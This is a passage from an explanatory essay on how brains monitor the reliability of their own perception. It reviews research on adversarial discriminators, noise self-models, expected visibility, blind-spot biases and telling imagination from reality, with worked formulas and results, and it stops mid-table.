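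Timmermans and colleagues suggest that the same general architecture could learn to tell a hallucination from an accurate perception, though none of these simulations tested this. They also point out that the second network can't influence the first, so a low bet never leads the system to look again.

### A discriminator for perceived and imagined states

A network can learn to separate perception from imagination without anyone checking its answers, as long as its training includes a record of which states the system generated itself. In *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, Gershman (2019) proposes that the brain learns this way. He borrows the idea from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 machine-learning method in which one network produces artificial data, such as pictures of faces, and another learns to distinguish it from real data.

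In the version Gershman adopts, the *generator* has two halves. One half takes sensory data, x, and infers their hidden cause, z, as when light on the retina leads to the interpretation "cat on the sofa". The other half starts from an imagined cause and produces the sensory data that it would give rise to. Both halves therefore yield pairs of data and causes. The *discriminator* receives a pair and outputs D(x, z), a number between 0 and 1 that is high if the pair looks perceived and low if it looks imagined. Training both networks together amounts to solving:

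min_G max_D  E_perceived[log D(x, z)] + E_imagined[log(1 − D(x, z))]

Each E stands for an average over pairs of that kind. The discriminator's training adjusts it to make the total as large as possible, which means outputs near 1 for perceived pairs and near 0 for imagined ones. The generator's training pushes the total the other way, which makes imagined pairs harder to distinguish from perceived ones. If a certain pair arises with frequency q from perception and g from imagination, the best possible discriminator gives it the value:

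D*(x, z) = q / (q + g)

The discriminator gives 0.9 to a pair that arises from the senses nine times as often as from imagination. If the generator becomes so good that the two frequencies are equal for every pair, the output is always 0.5, and the discriminator can no longer tell perception from imagination. This is the aim in machine learning, where engineers usually want the generator and often discard the discriminator. But a brain that relied on its discriminator to check its percepts would be better off if its generator never became that good.

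In software, the program keeps track of which half of the generator produced each pair. A brain would need some equivalent source of labels, because without one the proposal doesn't explain how the discriminator learns. Gershman also leaves open what learning rule the brain could use. The brain might learn from deliberate imagery, where the act of imagining could leave a trace, and apply what it had learned to images that arise involuntarily, but this is only a guess.

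The labels also record where a state came from, not whether it is true. When the driver sees water on a hot road, the percept comes from light that reached the eye, so a perfect discriminator would classify it as perceived. The method could detect dreams and hallucinations, but it isn't designed to detect illusions.

Gershman's main predictions concern a failed discriminator, which would accept imagined states as real. This would matter most in someone whose generator was also producing abnormal content. He uses the combination to explain delusions such as Capgras syndrome, in which a patient believes that an impostor has replaced a family member. Some people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes recognise familiar faces without the usual skin response, yet don't develop the delusion. In Gershman's terms, they have the abnormal content but an intact discriminator.

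The main rival account attributes delusions to a single fault, noise in the brain's prediction errors (the differences between what it expects and what it receives). Gershman objects that the noise would have to be very large to convince someone that their spouse was an impostor. He cites studies in which people with schizophrenia had no more internal noise than other people, and notes that autism, which researchers have linked to higher noise, isn't reliably associated with delusions. These objections are reasonable, but his own account doesn't explain why a faulty generator would produce one particular belief about a spouse.

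A faulty discriminator should also damage learning, because the generator improves only when the discriminator detects its unrealistic output. If the discriminator accepts everything, nothing corrects the generator, and its output should become less like the world. Gershman proposes testing this by studying how patients with schizophrenia or prefrontal damage learn statistical patterns. He calls his discussion "rampantly speculative", and the essay contains no simulation or new experiment.

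### Learning how noisy one's own signals usually are

A second system could also judge a percept by comparing it with what it has learned about percepts of that kind. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, propose that the brain does this by something like Bayes' rule, applied to its own noise:

P(noise | estimate) ∝ P(estimate | noise) × P(noise)

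The estimate is a momentary, imperfect reading of how noisy the current first-order state is. The prior, P(noise), is the noise the brain has learned to expect. When asked how sure they are, a person reports the posterior.

As an invented example, suppose noise is high in 70% of glimpses from the corner of the eye and in 10% of direct looks. The momentary reading is "clear" 80% of the time when noise is low and 40% of the time when it is high. After a "clear" reading from the corner of the eye, the probability that noise was high is (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 54%. A person who wrongly applied the expectation for direct looks would put it at about 5% and be far too confident.

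Winter and Peters argue in *Variance misperception under skewed empirical noise statistics explains overconfidence* that a mistake of this sort makes people overconfident about what they see at the edge of vision. In their comparison, models with accurate expectations about noise in each part of the visual field were not overconfident, but models with mistaken expectations could be. The momentary reading may also be wrong. According to *Variance misperception explains illusions of confidence in simple perceptual decisions* (2014), volunteers judged less reliable stimuli less accurately but were more confident about them because they were not sensitive enough to how variable the stimuli were.

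The prior is hard to observe directly because a confidence report reflects only the end result. Azimi Asrari and Peters (2025), in *Characterizing higher-order representations through generative diffusion models explains human decoded neurofeedback performance*, looked for it in data from a brain-training experiment in which a person lies in a scanner and tries to make a disc on a screen grow. The disc's size depends on how closely activity in one region of the person's brain matches a target pattern, but nobody tells them the target. Azimi Asrari and Peters suggest that people succeed by learning how their own representations vary and then reducing that variation.

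They built a model called NERD to test this. It is a *diffusion model*, a type of network that estimates the noise in a pattern and removes it step by step. Its input is a participant's brain activity, measured in small cubes of tissue called voxels. For each voxel, NERD estimates the mean and the spread of the noise, and it cleans the pattern over 40 steps. The experiment's own decoder then scores the result with a reward R, the quantity that had set the size of the disc. Training minimises:

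average of ‖ε − ε_θ‖² − λ × average of R

Here ε is the noise the program has added, ε_θ is the network's estimate of it, and λ sets how much the reward counts. The network learns from the reward by trial and error, making random variations and strengthening those that score well. A control model had the same architecture but learned by backpropagation, which calculates exactly how each connection should change to increase the reward, information the participants could not have had.

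Azimi Asrari and Peters trained both models on data from three studies. Both models eventually did the task much better than the participants, so the researchers stopped training each model when its patterns best matched the participant's. NERD and the control matched the patterns about equally well, but NERD was much better at predicting which participants had earned more reward. The researchers then sorted participants into two groups by the noise estimates the model had learned for them, and adding these groups improved the predictions further. The table gives the share of the variation in reward that each version explained.

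| Study | NERD | Control | NERD with groups | Control with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people) | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| 2 (12 people) | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 3 (9 people) | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Some of this success is built in, because the reward is a weighted sum of activity in the same voxels that the models had to match. NERD's advantage over the control is more informative, but it has at least two possible explanations, because NERD differs from the control both in having a term for noise and in learning by trial and error. People may learn this task by trial and error without representing their own noise. The figures with groups also need caution, because that analysis estimates four coefficients, which is a lot for 12 people and even more for nine.

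The second study also raises a problem about what counts as noise. Participants looked at a grey pattern and were rewarded for brain activity that the decoder associated with the colour red, so the closer they got to the target, the less their visual activity matched the scene. NERD may have captured how people steer their brain activity towards a rewarded state, but the reward does not indicate whether a percept is accurate.

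### Substitutes for the truth

*Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) sketches a design in which second networks would each read a layer of a perceptual network and estimate the probability that the layer's current state accurately represents the world. The researchers haven't built the system, but they list several signals that could be used to train it, including an adversarial one like Gershman's.

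One possible standard is the average of the first network's states over time. If the scene stays the same and the errors are random, the errors cancel out in the average, so a state's distance from the average shows roughly how wrong it is. This would work for the person comparing weights of 18 and 20 grams. With the Müller-Lyer figure, the illusion shifts the average itself. If a 10-centimetre line looks 12 centimetres long on average, the second network will learn to fully trust impressions of 12 and distrust the occasional correct impression of 10.

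Another signal is agreement between the senses. Demin and colleagues give the example of checking a sound by looking, which helps as long as the two senses make different mistakes. But in the sound-induced flash illusion, a network that compared vision with hearing would find two flashes and two beeps, and so accept the false flash. Demin and colleagues also suggest checking whether a percept changes as it should when the viewer moves. This could expose the retreating puddle on the road, but the system would need information about its own movement.

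When no such check is available, they propose using prediction error. The second network predicts the next state of the first from earlier ones, and the larger the error, the less it trusts the new state:

prediction error = ‖h(Sₜ) − ĥ(Sₜ)‖²

Here h(Sₜ) is the first network's actual state at time t and ĥ(Sₜ) is the predicted one. The reasoning is that signals from the world are often more predictable than hallucinations caused by random noise. This may well be true on average, but a prediction can fail either because the percept is faulty or because the world has changed.

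Suppose a camera tracks the position of a cat along a wall, and the system predicts that each reading will equal the last. Let W be the variance of the cat's movements between readings and A the variance of the camera's errors, both in square centimetres. If all of these are independent and average zero, the average squared prediction error is:

W + 2A

The camera's variance counts twice because both readings contain an error. A good camera watching a restless cat might have W = 16 and A = 1, and a poor camera watching a sleepy cat might have W = 2 and A = 8. The average is 18 in both cases, so a network that relied on it would rate the two cameras as equally reliable, although the second is typically off by almost 3 centimetres and the first by 1. The same problem arises with a single reading. If the cat jumps, the error is large and the network rates a correct percept as unreliable.

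A network trained only on prediction error would make the opposite mistake with constant faults, trusting them because they are predictable. A camera that places the cat 10 centimetres too far to the left in every reading adds nothing to that error. The stripes that the visual system fills in across the blind spot also match what one would predict from their surroundings.

The order of the prediction errors can help show whether the cat moved or the camera misread it, which their size alone cannot. When the cat moves 4 centimetres and stays there, the prediction is wrong once. When the camera misreads a still cat by 4 centimetres, the prediction is wrong by +4 and then, as the reading returns to normal, by −4. Over many readings, the average product of one prediction error and the next is −A, which is −1 for the good camera and −8 for the poor one. So a system can separate its own faults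 from changes in the world if it assumes that the cat's moves are independent of one another and that the camera's errors don't last. These assumptions play the same role as object permanence in MetaCOG, and a lasting artifact, such as a smear on the lens, would make the method fail.

The last of Demin and colleagues' signals makes such assumptions explicit. The first network generates interpretations of the sensory data, and the second scores each one by multiplying its prior by its likelihood. Errors in the likelihoods therefore carry over to the scores. The newcomer on the hot road underestimated the false-detection rate, and so would score "dry road" too low and trust the false percept of water.

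A model of the world can therefore provide the missing information about error only if it includes a fairly accurate model of the perceiver. Demin and colleagues mention methods that train the proposing and scoring networks together. But if both learn from the same percepts, a constant artifact can become part of the scoring network's model of the world, and the two networks' outputs will then agree on it.

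## What people know about their own perception

People rely on a model of their own vision when they decide that something isn't there. Someone who glances at a bare kitchen table and sees no keys can be fairly sure that the keys are somewhere else. If newspapers cover the table, the person can be much less sure after the same glance, because they think they could easily have missed the keys.

In *Beliefs About Perception Shape Perceptual Inference*, Mazor, Moran and Press (2025) distinguish *visibility*, which is how likely a person is to detect an object that is present, from *expected visibility*, which is how likely the person believes they are to detect it. Expected visibility is one minus the miss rate that people attribute to themselves. This belief can affect a decision without being conscious, so psychologists can use judgements of absence to study a self-model without asking people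 to describe it.

### An observer that can only detect presence

A person could also decide that something is absent without a self-model, by following a fixed rule such as "say no if nothing has turned up after two seconds". To find out whether people use a self-model or a fixed rule, Mazor and colleagues built an *ideal observer*, a simulation that makes the best decisions its evidence allows. It has a single sensor that switches on or stays off in each of a series of samples. In their example, the sensor switches on in 20% of samples when the target is present and, because of noise, in 5% when it is absent.

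An "on" is therefore four times as likely if the target is present (0.20 / 0.05), but an "off" is only about 1.19 times as likely if the target is absent (0.95 / 0.80). After each sample, the simulated observer either answers or waits for another. The reward for a right answer shrinks with time, so the observer answers once waiting would reduce its expected reward more than the extra accuracy would raise it. Because each "off" is only weak evidence of absence, the observer takes longer to decide that the target is absent, and is less confident when it does.

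Covering part of the display makes the sensor switch on less often. The model represents this by multiplying both probabilities by a number α between 0 and 1. The last row of the table gives the number of consecutive "offs" that would take an observer from even odds to an invented threshold of 9 to 1 odds that the target is absent.

| | No cover (α = 1) | Some cover (α = 0.8) | More cover (α = 0.6) |
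|---|---|---|---|
| An "on" favours presence by | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| An "off" favours absence by | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| "Offs" needed for 9 to 1 | 13 | 17 | 23 |

The cover makes an "off" weaker evidence but doesn't change what an "on" means. To allow for this, an observer has to know how the cover affects its own sensor. The model therefore has a second number, ᾱ, for the observer's belief about α, which may be wrong.

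Mazor and colleagues compared two versions. One ignores the cover and gives every "off" the same weight. Its sensor switches on less often behind more cover, so it responds "absent" sooner and makes fewer false detections. The other uses the exact value of α. Behind more cover, it takes longer to respond "absent", and because waiting even longer would help little, it responds with less certainty and makes more false detections.

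### Letters behind black bars

In three online experiments, people looked for a letter in a patch of flickering visual noise and said whether it was there. The letter was present in half of the trials, and the patch kept flickering until they answered. In the first experiment, scattered black dots covered 5% or 15% of the patch. In the other two, black bars covered two or six whole rows. The third experiment also had a patch on either side that always contained the letter behind the same bars, so people could see how hard it would be to spot. The analyses included 251, 234 and 250 people, respectively.

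The researchers first had to check that people infer absence from a lack of evidence and don't perceive it directly. In the first experiment, correct "absent" answers took 1.79 seconds and correct "present" answers took 1.33, and the other two experiments showed similar gaps. The noise provided a better check, because it sometimes looks a little like the letter by chance. When the letter was there, a stronger likeness in the first 300 milliseconds led to faster answers in all three experiments. If people gathered evidence of absence in the same way, a likeness should slow their "absent" answers just as much. It slowed them only in the first experiment, and the effect was weaker.

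The covers made real letters harder to see. In the second experiment, for example, people found 78% of the letters behind two bars and 66% of those behind six. The trials without a letter are more informative because the two simulated observers behave in opposite ways on them.

| With more cover and no letter | Observer that ignores the cover | Observer that allows for it | People |
|---|---|---|---|
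| False detections | Fewer | More | No clear change with dots, more with bars |
| Correct "absent" answers | Faster | Slower | No change on average |
| Confidence in those answers | Not lower | Lower | Lower |

False detections rose from 13% to 15% in the second experiment and from 19% to 23% in the third. The increase was reliably larger in the third, which suggests that the extra patches helped people allow for the bars. Confidence, which the researchers measured only in the second experiment, fell from 0.87 to 0.83 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. Both results fit an observer that allows for the bars. But the speed of correct "absent" answers changed by at most 20 milliseconds in every experiment, which fits neither an observer that allows for the bars nor one that ignores them.

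### Opposite effects in different people

An average effect can be zero even when individual people show effects in opposite directions. Mazor and colleagues therefore brought back ten people from each of the last two experiments and collected almost 900 trials from most of them. More cover reliably slowed "absent" answers in four of the 20 people and sped them up in another four, whereas chance would produce about one reliable effect in total.

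These differences were stable. The researchers repeatedly split each person's trials into random halves, and the effect went in the same direction in both halves 72% of the time in one group and 86% in the other, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People who slowed down behind more cover also tended to make more false detections there, whereas someone who was simply being careful would have made fewer.

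Mazor and colleagues infer that people differ in how much expected visibility affects their decisions, apart from any differences in how well they see. They fitted versions of the model to each of the 20 participants. The version that ignores the cover fitted six people best, and the version that allows for it perfectly fitted four. Nine were best fitted by a version in which the cover's believed and real effects could differ by any amount, and one by a model with a sensor for absence. In the three full samples, people behaved on average as if the cover mattered less than it really did.

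The model can't be used to tell whether someone lacks the knowledge or has it and doesn't use it. In the third experiment, the extra patches made the effect of the bars easy to see, and some people still answered faster, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Some may have reported whether they saw a letter rather than whether one was there. Others may have been impatient. If they knew that evidence would be slow to arrive, they may have seen little point in waiting for it, and their faster answers would then come from self-knowledge rather than a lack of it.

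### Confidence that follows a false belief

The bars affected visibility and expected visibility in the same direction, so the lower confidence could have come from either. Schipper and Mazor (2025), in *Confidence in absence as confidence in counterfactual visibility*, separated the two by changing the size of the letters. The letters were made of coarse blocks, and shrinking the image made them slightly easier to detect (d′ was 3.05 for small letters and 2.88 for large ones). Most people don't expect this. When asked afterwards, 92 participants said the small letters were harder, 38 said the large ones were, and 85 had noticed no difference.

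When people correctly reported a letter, they were more confident if it was small, which matched how well they could see it. When they correctly reported that there was no letter, they were more confident if the patch was large (0.78 against 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1). In a second experiment, people rated their confidence before the noise appeared, when they had seen only an empty frame the size of the coming patch. They expected to do better with the large frame (0.78 against 0.73), but they did worse with it.

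The effects on confidence in absence are small, but they are hard to explain without a self-model, because those trials had no letter for people to see well or badly. The ideal observer did less well here. When Schipper and Mazor fitted it to people's answers and response times, it predicted higher confidence in absence for small patches, the reverse of what they found. Confidence seems to draw on beliefs in some way that the ideal observer leaves out.

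People can also pick up such expectations during an experiment. In *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness* (Olawole-Scott and Yon, 2023), volunteers judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. For each volunteer, one colour usually went with strong motion (52% of the dots moved together) and another with weak motion (4%). Nobody told them about this link. On the critical trials, the motion was medium-strength whatever the colour.

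Volunteers were no more accurate on these trials when the colour led them to expect strong motion, but they reported being confident 71% of the time, against 64% when they expected weak motion. In a second experiment, with clouds of dots that were harder to judge, the figures were 46% and 42%. Volunteers might have been more confident because they had learned that they usually do well with blue dots, without expecting anything about the motion. A third experiment therefore dropped the confidence question and asked how clear the motion looked. People rated the same motion as slightly clearer when they expected it to be strong (0.60 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1).

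Olawole-Scott and Yon explain this as a weighted average:

inferred strength = w × expected strength + (1 − w) × evidence

With an invented weight of 0.2, a cloud with 28% of its dots moving together would seem like one with about 33% after the "strong" colour and about 23% after the "weak" one. The volunteers had learned about the dots, not their own eyes, so this is only indirect evidence about self-models. But it shows that expectations about the quality of a percept can change how it seems without making it more accurate.

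### Predicting one's own searches

Asking people to predict their own performance is a more direct way to find out what they believe about their vision. In *Internal models of visual search are rich, person-specific, and mostly accurate*, Mazor, Siegel and Tenenbaum asked people to predict how long they would take to find a target among other items, and then had them do the searches. People earned points if they were at least as fast as they had predicted, and more points if they had predicted a shorter time.

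Some searches don't get slower as items are added. A red square stands out immediately among green squares, and each extra green square added no measurable time. When the other items were green squares, red circles and green circles, people had to check both colour and shape to find the red square, and each extra item added about 15 milliseconds. People knew that more items usually mean a longer search and that searching for colour alone is easier, but they still predicted that each extra item would add about 18 milliseconds to a colour search.

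Asking people for a number may have hidden some of what they knew. In an earlier experiment that Mazor and colleagues describe, people could tell almost at once that a colour was missing from a display, even in their first few trials. They must have expected the colour to stand out, or they would have kept searching.

The next two experiments used unfamiliar letters, such as those in an alphabet from the television series *Futurama*, always with ten items around the target. People's predictions still correlated with their search times, at 0.44 in one experiment and 0.10 in the other, where search times varied little. The predictions reflected more than how similar the two letters looked. Finding an unfamiliar letter among familiar ones is usually quicker than the reverse, although the two letters are equally similar in both cases. When the researchers matched each prediction with the search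 time for the same two letters with their roles swapped, the correlation disappeared.

The researchers also compared each person's predictions with other people's search times, to test whether the predictions reflected anything specific to that person. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.41 with other people's times and 0.44 with their own, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, the correlations were 0.04 and 0.10, a statistically reliable difference. So people seem to know something about their own searching in particular, though in the first experiment nearly everything that made their predictions good would have applied to anyone. The bonus could also explain why predictions matched people's own times better, since people may have tried harder on searches for which they remembered setting themselves a tight target.

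### Knowing which way a percept is off

A person who knows that large displays take longer to search knows when their vision does badly. Knowing the direction of its errors is a further step. *Introspecting visual biases* (Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips, 2026) reports that people can identify this direction for three well-known effects. People tend to underestimate the number of dots in a cloud shown for a moment. A circle looks smaller when large circles surround it. People remember a moving object as having vanished further along its path than it did.

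In each experiment, participants made an estimate and then said in which direction they thought it was wrong. They showed the usual biases, but correctly said that they had guessed too few dots. With the circles and the moving fish, their answers tracked the direction of their errors from trial to trial.

If this holds up, people can sense more than whether they are doing well or badly, even for processes that many psychologists assume are closed to introspection. But the work is a conference talk from May 2026, and its abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. The dot result might also reflect general knowledge, since anyone who has guessed the number of sweets in a jar may have learned that they guess low. The trial-by-trial results are harder to explain that way. It is also odd that people who knew their estimate was too low hadn't already raised it. Perhaps they worked out the direction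 of their error only when someone asked.

### Gaps that people don't allow for

This kind of knowledge fails most plainly at the blind spot. In four of five experiments by Ehinger and colleagues, people had to choose which of two striped patches was continuous, and they favoured the one in the blind spot by about 14% overall. In the other experiment, they had to choose the patch with an inset. The patch in the blind spot was the better choice, because only it could be hiding an inset, but people preferred the other patch by about 8%. So people treat what they see in the blind spot as better evidence of unbroken stripes, rather than simply preferring to choose that patch.

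A mind that learned only from its percepts might come to believe that insets never appear in its blind spot, because nobody ever sees one there. Ehinger and colleagues tested whether people had learned this during the experiment by also never showing insets at a second location, just above the blind spot. The preference there stayed at about 6%, too weak to distinguish from zero, while the preference for the blind spot was about 15%. An hour's experience therefore doesn't explain the bias, although a lifetime's might. The researchers also suggest, in an explanation they call speculative, that the brain compares its guess about the stripes with incoming signals, and that in the blind spot there are none to contradict it.

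People were more cautious about a line when they could see that a disc hid its middle. But people can also miss gaps that arise outside the eye, as in two studies cited by Baykan and colleagues. In one, listeners trusted a tone as much when their hearing had filled it in behind a burst of noise as when it really continued. In the other, people estimating the number of objects in a partly covered scene underestimated how many were hidden, but were as confident as when nothing was covered. They could see the cover, but nothing in view suggested that whole objects lay behind it.

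People also overestimate what they would notice. In experiments on *change blindness*, something large in a picture or film changes during a brief flicker or a cut, and many viewers miss it. In 2000 the psychologist Daniel Levin and his colleagues described such changes to people who hadn't seen the films. Most were sure they would notice changes that hardly any of the original viewers had noticed.

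The evidence on the edge of vision is less consistent. In a 2015 study by Solovey and colleagues, people looked for a faint pattern at the centre of their vision or to the side. The researchers raised the contrast at the side until people could detect the pattern equally well in both places. People still reported seeing a pattern more often at the side, whether or not one was there. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* describes a similar bias in a driving simulator, where people judged the colour of pedestrians' clothes in places they weren't attending to. Some researchers conclude that people experience more detail at the edge of vision than their eyes supply. *Deflating inflation* calls the evidence for this equivocal.

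People trust the edge of their vision too little in some tasks and too much in others. In *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi (2021) asked people to judge the tilt of striped patches at the centre and at the side, and then to say which judgement was more likely to be right. People trusted the side too little, and needed stronger evidence there to feel equally sure. *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task* reports the opposite for judging what kind of scene a picture shows. People may judge tilt by a rule such as "fine detail is better at the centre", and have no such rule for the general character of a scene. That would also fit the volunteers who went on trusting the centre in dim light, though Men and Schütz think that a general preference for filled-in content may have contributed.

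### Whether feedback explains the pattern

People might know most about the features of their vision that cause mistakes they notice. Everyone has searched for something in clutter and noticed how long it took. But people who miss a change in a film usually never find out. The blind spot seldom causes mistakes when both eyes are open. People can learn to allow for the gap at the center of their night vision if they have a reason to, as amateur astronomers do when they look slightly to one side of a faint star.

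But when experimenters supply feedback, it often seems to make little difference. Schipper and Mazor told people after every answer whether they were right, yet at the end, those who said small letters were harder still outnumbered those who said large letters were by more than two to one. The effect of letter size on people's confidence that a letter was absent did shrink over the four blocks of trials, which the researchers interpret as learning. The effect also shrank, though by less, when the letter was present, and the researchers have no firm explanation for that.

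This was a weak test because the feedback contained so little information. With the average d′ values and no bias towards either answer, a person would make about 2.0 errors in 32 trials with small letters and 2.4 in 32 with large ones. That difference is too small for anyone to learn from it which size was harder. If people did learn, they probably relied on something else, such as how quickly the letter emerged from the noise.

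The people who ignored the black bars also got feedback after every trial. They made plenty of errors they could have learned from, but those who sped up when there was more cover were no less accurate overall than the others, so the feedback gave them little reason to change.

This explanation has more trouble with peripheral vision. In *Deflating inflation*, people kept reporting too many patterns there even with feedback after every trial, though learning of each false detection should have weakened the habit. Either an hour of correction is too little to change a lifelong rule, or the bias arises at a stage of vision that such beliefs don't affect. The explanation also fits the results on visual biases poorly, because hardly anyone gets to check how many dots they saw or where a fish disappeared.

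Feedback therefore explains only part of the pattern. It also matters whether people can tell, at the time, that they are in a situation where their vision does badly. People can see black bars, a crowded display or a covered line, and they allow for them at least roughly, but nothing in the percept marks the blind spot or a missed change. Schipper and Mazor cite related work by Kanai and colleagues, in which people's confidence that something was absent tracked their accuracy when the experimenters made detection harder by distracting them, but not when the experimenters degraded the percept in ways people couldn't monitor.

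People seem to need a visible sign to know when a rule applies, and informative feedback to get the rule right. With only the sign, they can attach the wrong rule to it, as they do with the size of letters. The blind-spot task could test whether people need both. After each choice, experimenters could tell volunteers whether the blind spot had hidden an inset, and in half of the trials they could also mark the blind spot's position on the screen. If people need both, volunteers should stop preferring the filled-in patch mainly when they can see the mark.

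## Telling imagination from perception

A person who pictures an apple usually knows they are picturing it, so a mental image is probably easier to recognise as something the mind produced than the stripes the brain fills in across a blind spot. But imagery uses much of the brain's visual system, and in experiments people sometimes mistake a mental image for something on a screen, or the reverse.

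In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain why the brain would use its visual system for imagining. Someone buying a couch can imagine turning it on its side to find out whether it would fit through the front door. The answer is useful only if the imagined couch behaves like a real one. The brain's knowledge of how objects look as they turn is stored in the connections of its perceptual system, which has learned them from years of watching things move. A second copy of the whole system just for imagining would take up a great many neurons. A copy of only the current representation of the couch would lack those connections, so the brain couldn't use it to work out how the couch would look when turned. Dijkstra and colleagues compare this to photographing the screen of a video game, which records the state of the game but not the rules needed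 to work out what happens next.

The efficient solution is to run the simulation in the perceptual system itself, but then activity representing a couch in the doorway no longer shows whether a couch is there.

Brain scans have long suggested that seeing and imagining use the same areas, but a scan averages over many thousands of neurons, so two separate populations could lie side by side in one area. Wadia, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex*, looked at single neurons instead. Their volunteers were people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. Wadia and colleagues recorded 714 neurons in 16 patients, in a region on the underside of the brain that represents objects. They described each picture by 50 numbers, which they took from an artificial network that recognises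 images. About 80% of the neurons that responded to pictures followed an *axis code*, in which each neuron has a preferred direction in the space of these numbers and responds in proportion to how far the object lies along it:

response ≈ baseline + gain × (w · x)

Here x is the object's list of numbers and w is the neuron's preferred direction. A neuron whose direction runs from smooth to spiky, for example, would fire little for an egg and a lot for a hedgehog. When the patients imagined objects they had seen earlier, about 40% of the neurons with an axis code followed the same code. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, think the true overlap is probably higher, because noise in the recordings would hide some of it.

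### Cues to where a signal came from

The best-known account of how people tell memories of real events from memories of imagined ones is the *source-monitoring framework*, developed by the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* (Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues, 2023) describes the framework this way: a memory has no label that gives its source, so people infer the source from cues. Memories of real events tend to contain more detail about sensations and surroundings, and memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental work of producing them. In a typical experiment, volunteers read a list of words and either see a picture of each object or imagine it. Later they have to say which they did. People can use similar cues to judge a current experience, but each cue fails in some cases.

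Detail is an imperfect cue to whether something is imagined or perceived. Dijkstra and colleagues point out that some uses of imagination need fine detail. For example, after a bout of food poisoning, avoiding foods that look or taste like the meal that caused it requires recalling that meal's look and taste quite precisely. People may also imagine details they don't need, such as the couch's colour when judging whether it fits through the door. And some percepts contain very little detail, such as a shape glimpsed at dusk.

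Strength is a related cue. Mental images are usually fainter than percepts, probably because the eyes send no input during imagery, which leaves some neurons in the first visual area of the cortex inactive. But Wadia, describing the single-neuron results in *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (WGCU, 2026), said that the neurons that became active again during imagery did so "with roughly equal strength". The total signal could still be weaker in imagery, because many of the neurons did not become active again. Fleming and Dijkstra also note that a computer program could tell seen objects from imagined ones using only a small number of these neurons. The region therefore contains information that a discriminator like the one Gershman proposes could learn to use, but nobody yet knows what the program relied on. The patients had their eyes closed while imagining,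 which may have made the two conditions easier to tell apart.

The last main cue is intention. When a person moves their eyes, the image on each retina shifts, but the room doesn't seem to move. The usual explanation is that the brain uses a *forward model* to predict the sensory effects of a movement from the command to make it, then discounts what it predicted. Some theorists apply the same idea to thought. If the brain can predict an image or a silent sentence from the intention to produce it, it can attribute the result to itself. On this view, a person whose predictions fail may hear their own inner speech as someone else's voice.

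Images often come to mind unintentionally, yet people rarely mistake them for real things. Effort isn't unique to imagination, because attending to something real can also take effort. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that neither how detailed an experience is nor how much control a person has over it separates imagination from perception in all cases, and that the brain probably weighs several cues to reach a graded judgement.

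### One trial per person

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects, such as a banana, at a spot on a wall. Without telling them, she projected faint pictures of the same objects onto that spot. None of them noticed the pictures, and one remarked, "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real". This result, known as the *Perky effect*, suggests that people mistake a real signal for imagination if it matches what they intended to imagine.

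Later results were mixed. Gershman describes work by Segal and Fusella in which imagery made people worse at detecting real stimuli, especially when the image and the stimulus involved the same sense, and other work in which imagery helped. Quanta Magazine's *Is it real or imagined* (2023) explains one difficulty with many of the later experiments, which used repeated trials. Once people know that a real picture may appear, they look for it, so the experiment no longer tests whether they would mistake it for their own image.

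Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by using only one test trial per person. Online volunteers watched flickering noise, imagined stripes that tilted left or right, and rated how vivid their image was from 1 to 5. For nine trials the screen showed only noise. On the tenth, real stripes slowly appeared until they were just about visible. These had the same tilt as the imagined stripes for half of the volunteers and were at right angles to them for the other half. After rating their image, the volunteers said whether there had been real stripes on the screen or they had only imagined them.

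The researchers compared three models. In each, X is the evidence from the screen, V is the strength of the mental image, and α is a weight. The person answers "real" if the perceptual signal, P, exceeds a threshold, and uses I to rate how vivid their image is.

| Model | Formulas | "Real" answers when the tilts match | Vividness when people answer "real" (matching tilts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | P = X, I = V | No change | No change |
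| Explaining away (Perky) | P = αX − V, I = V | Fewer | Lower |
| Mixing | P = I = V + αX | More | Higher |

Only the mixing model predicted the results. It implies that people don't have separate access to what they see and what they imagine, which may seem odd. When the tilts matched, 41% of 146 people said the stripes were real, compared with 25% of 126 people when the tilts differed. With matching tilts, those who said "real" had rated their imagery at 3.12 on average, and those who said "imagined" had rated it at 2.16. With different tilts, the difference was in the same direction but smaller, and could have been due to chance.

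Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment with 339 people to check whether the real stripes had surprised people, leading them to rate those instead of their mental image. This time, no stripes were ever shown. Forty people still said that there had been real stripes on the screen, and their average vividness rating for that trial was 2.80, compared with 2.29 for the others. These 40 people can't have been rating real stripes.

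In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 36 people who reported stripes of the wrong tilt. When the tilts differed, the wrong tilt was the one people were imagining, so some of those excluded may have mistaken a purely mental image for a real one. If all 36 had been in that group and their answers had counted as "real", the group's figure would have risen from 25% to about 42%, and the gap between the groups would have disappeared. Even in this most extreme case, the result would support mixing, because many people would have mistaken imagery for reality. But matching imagery would not have made people more likely to report stripes overall.

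### How close imagery comes to the threshold

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much matching imagery adds to the signal. If the signal has the same spread in both groups and everyone uses the same threshold, the answer is the difference between the two z values:

z(0.41) − z(0.25) ≈ −0.228 + 0.674 ≈ 0.45

So matching imagery adds about 0.45 standard deviations. The second experiment provides one more point on the same scale.

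| On the screen | Imagined | Said "real" | Average signal relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Same tilt | 41% | −0.23 |
| Stripes | Other tilt | 25% | −0.67 |
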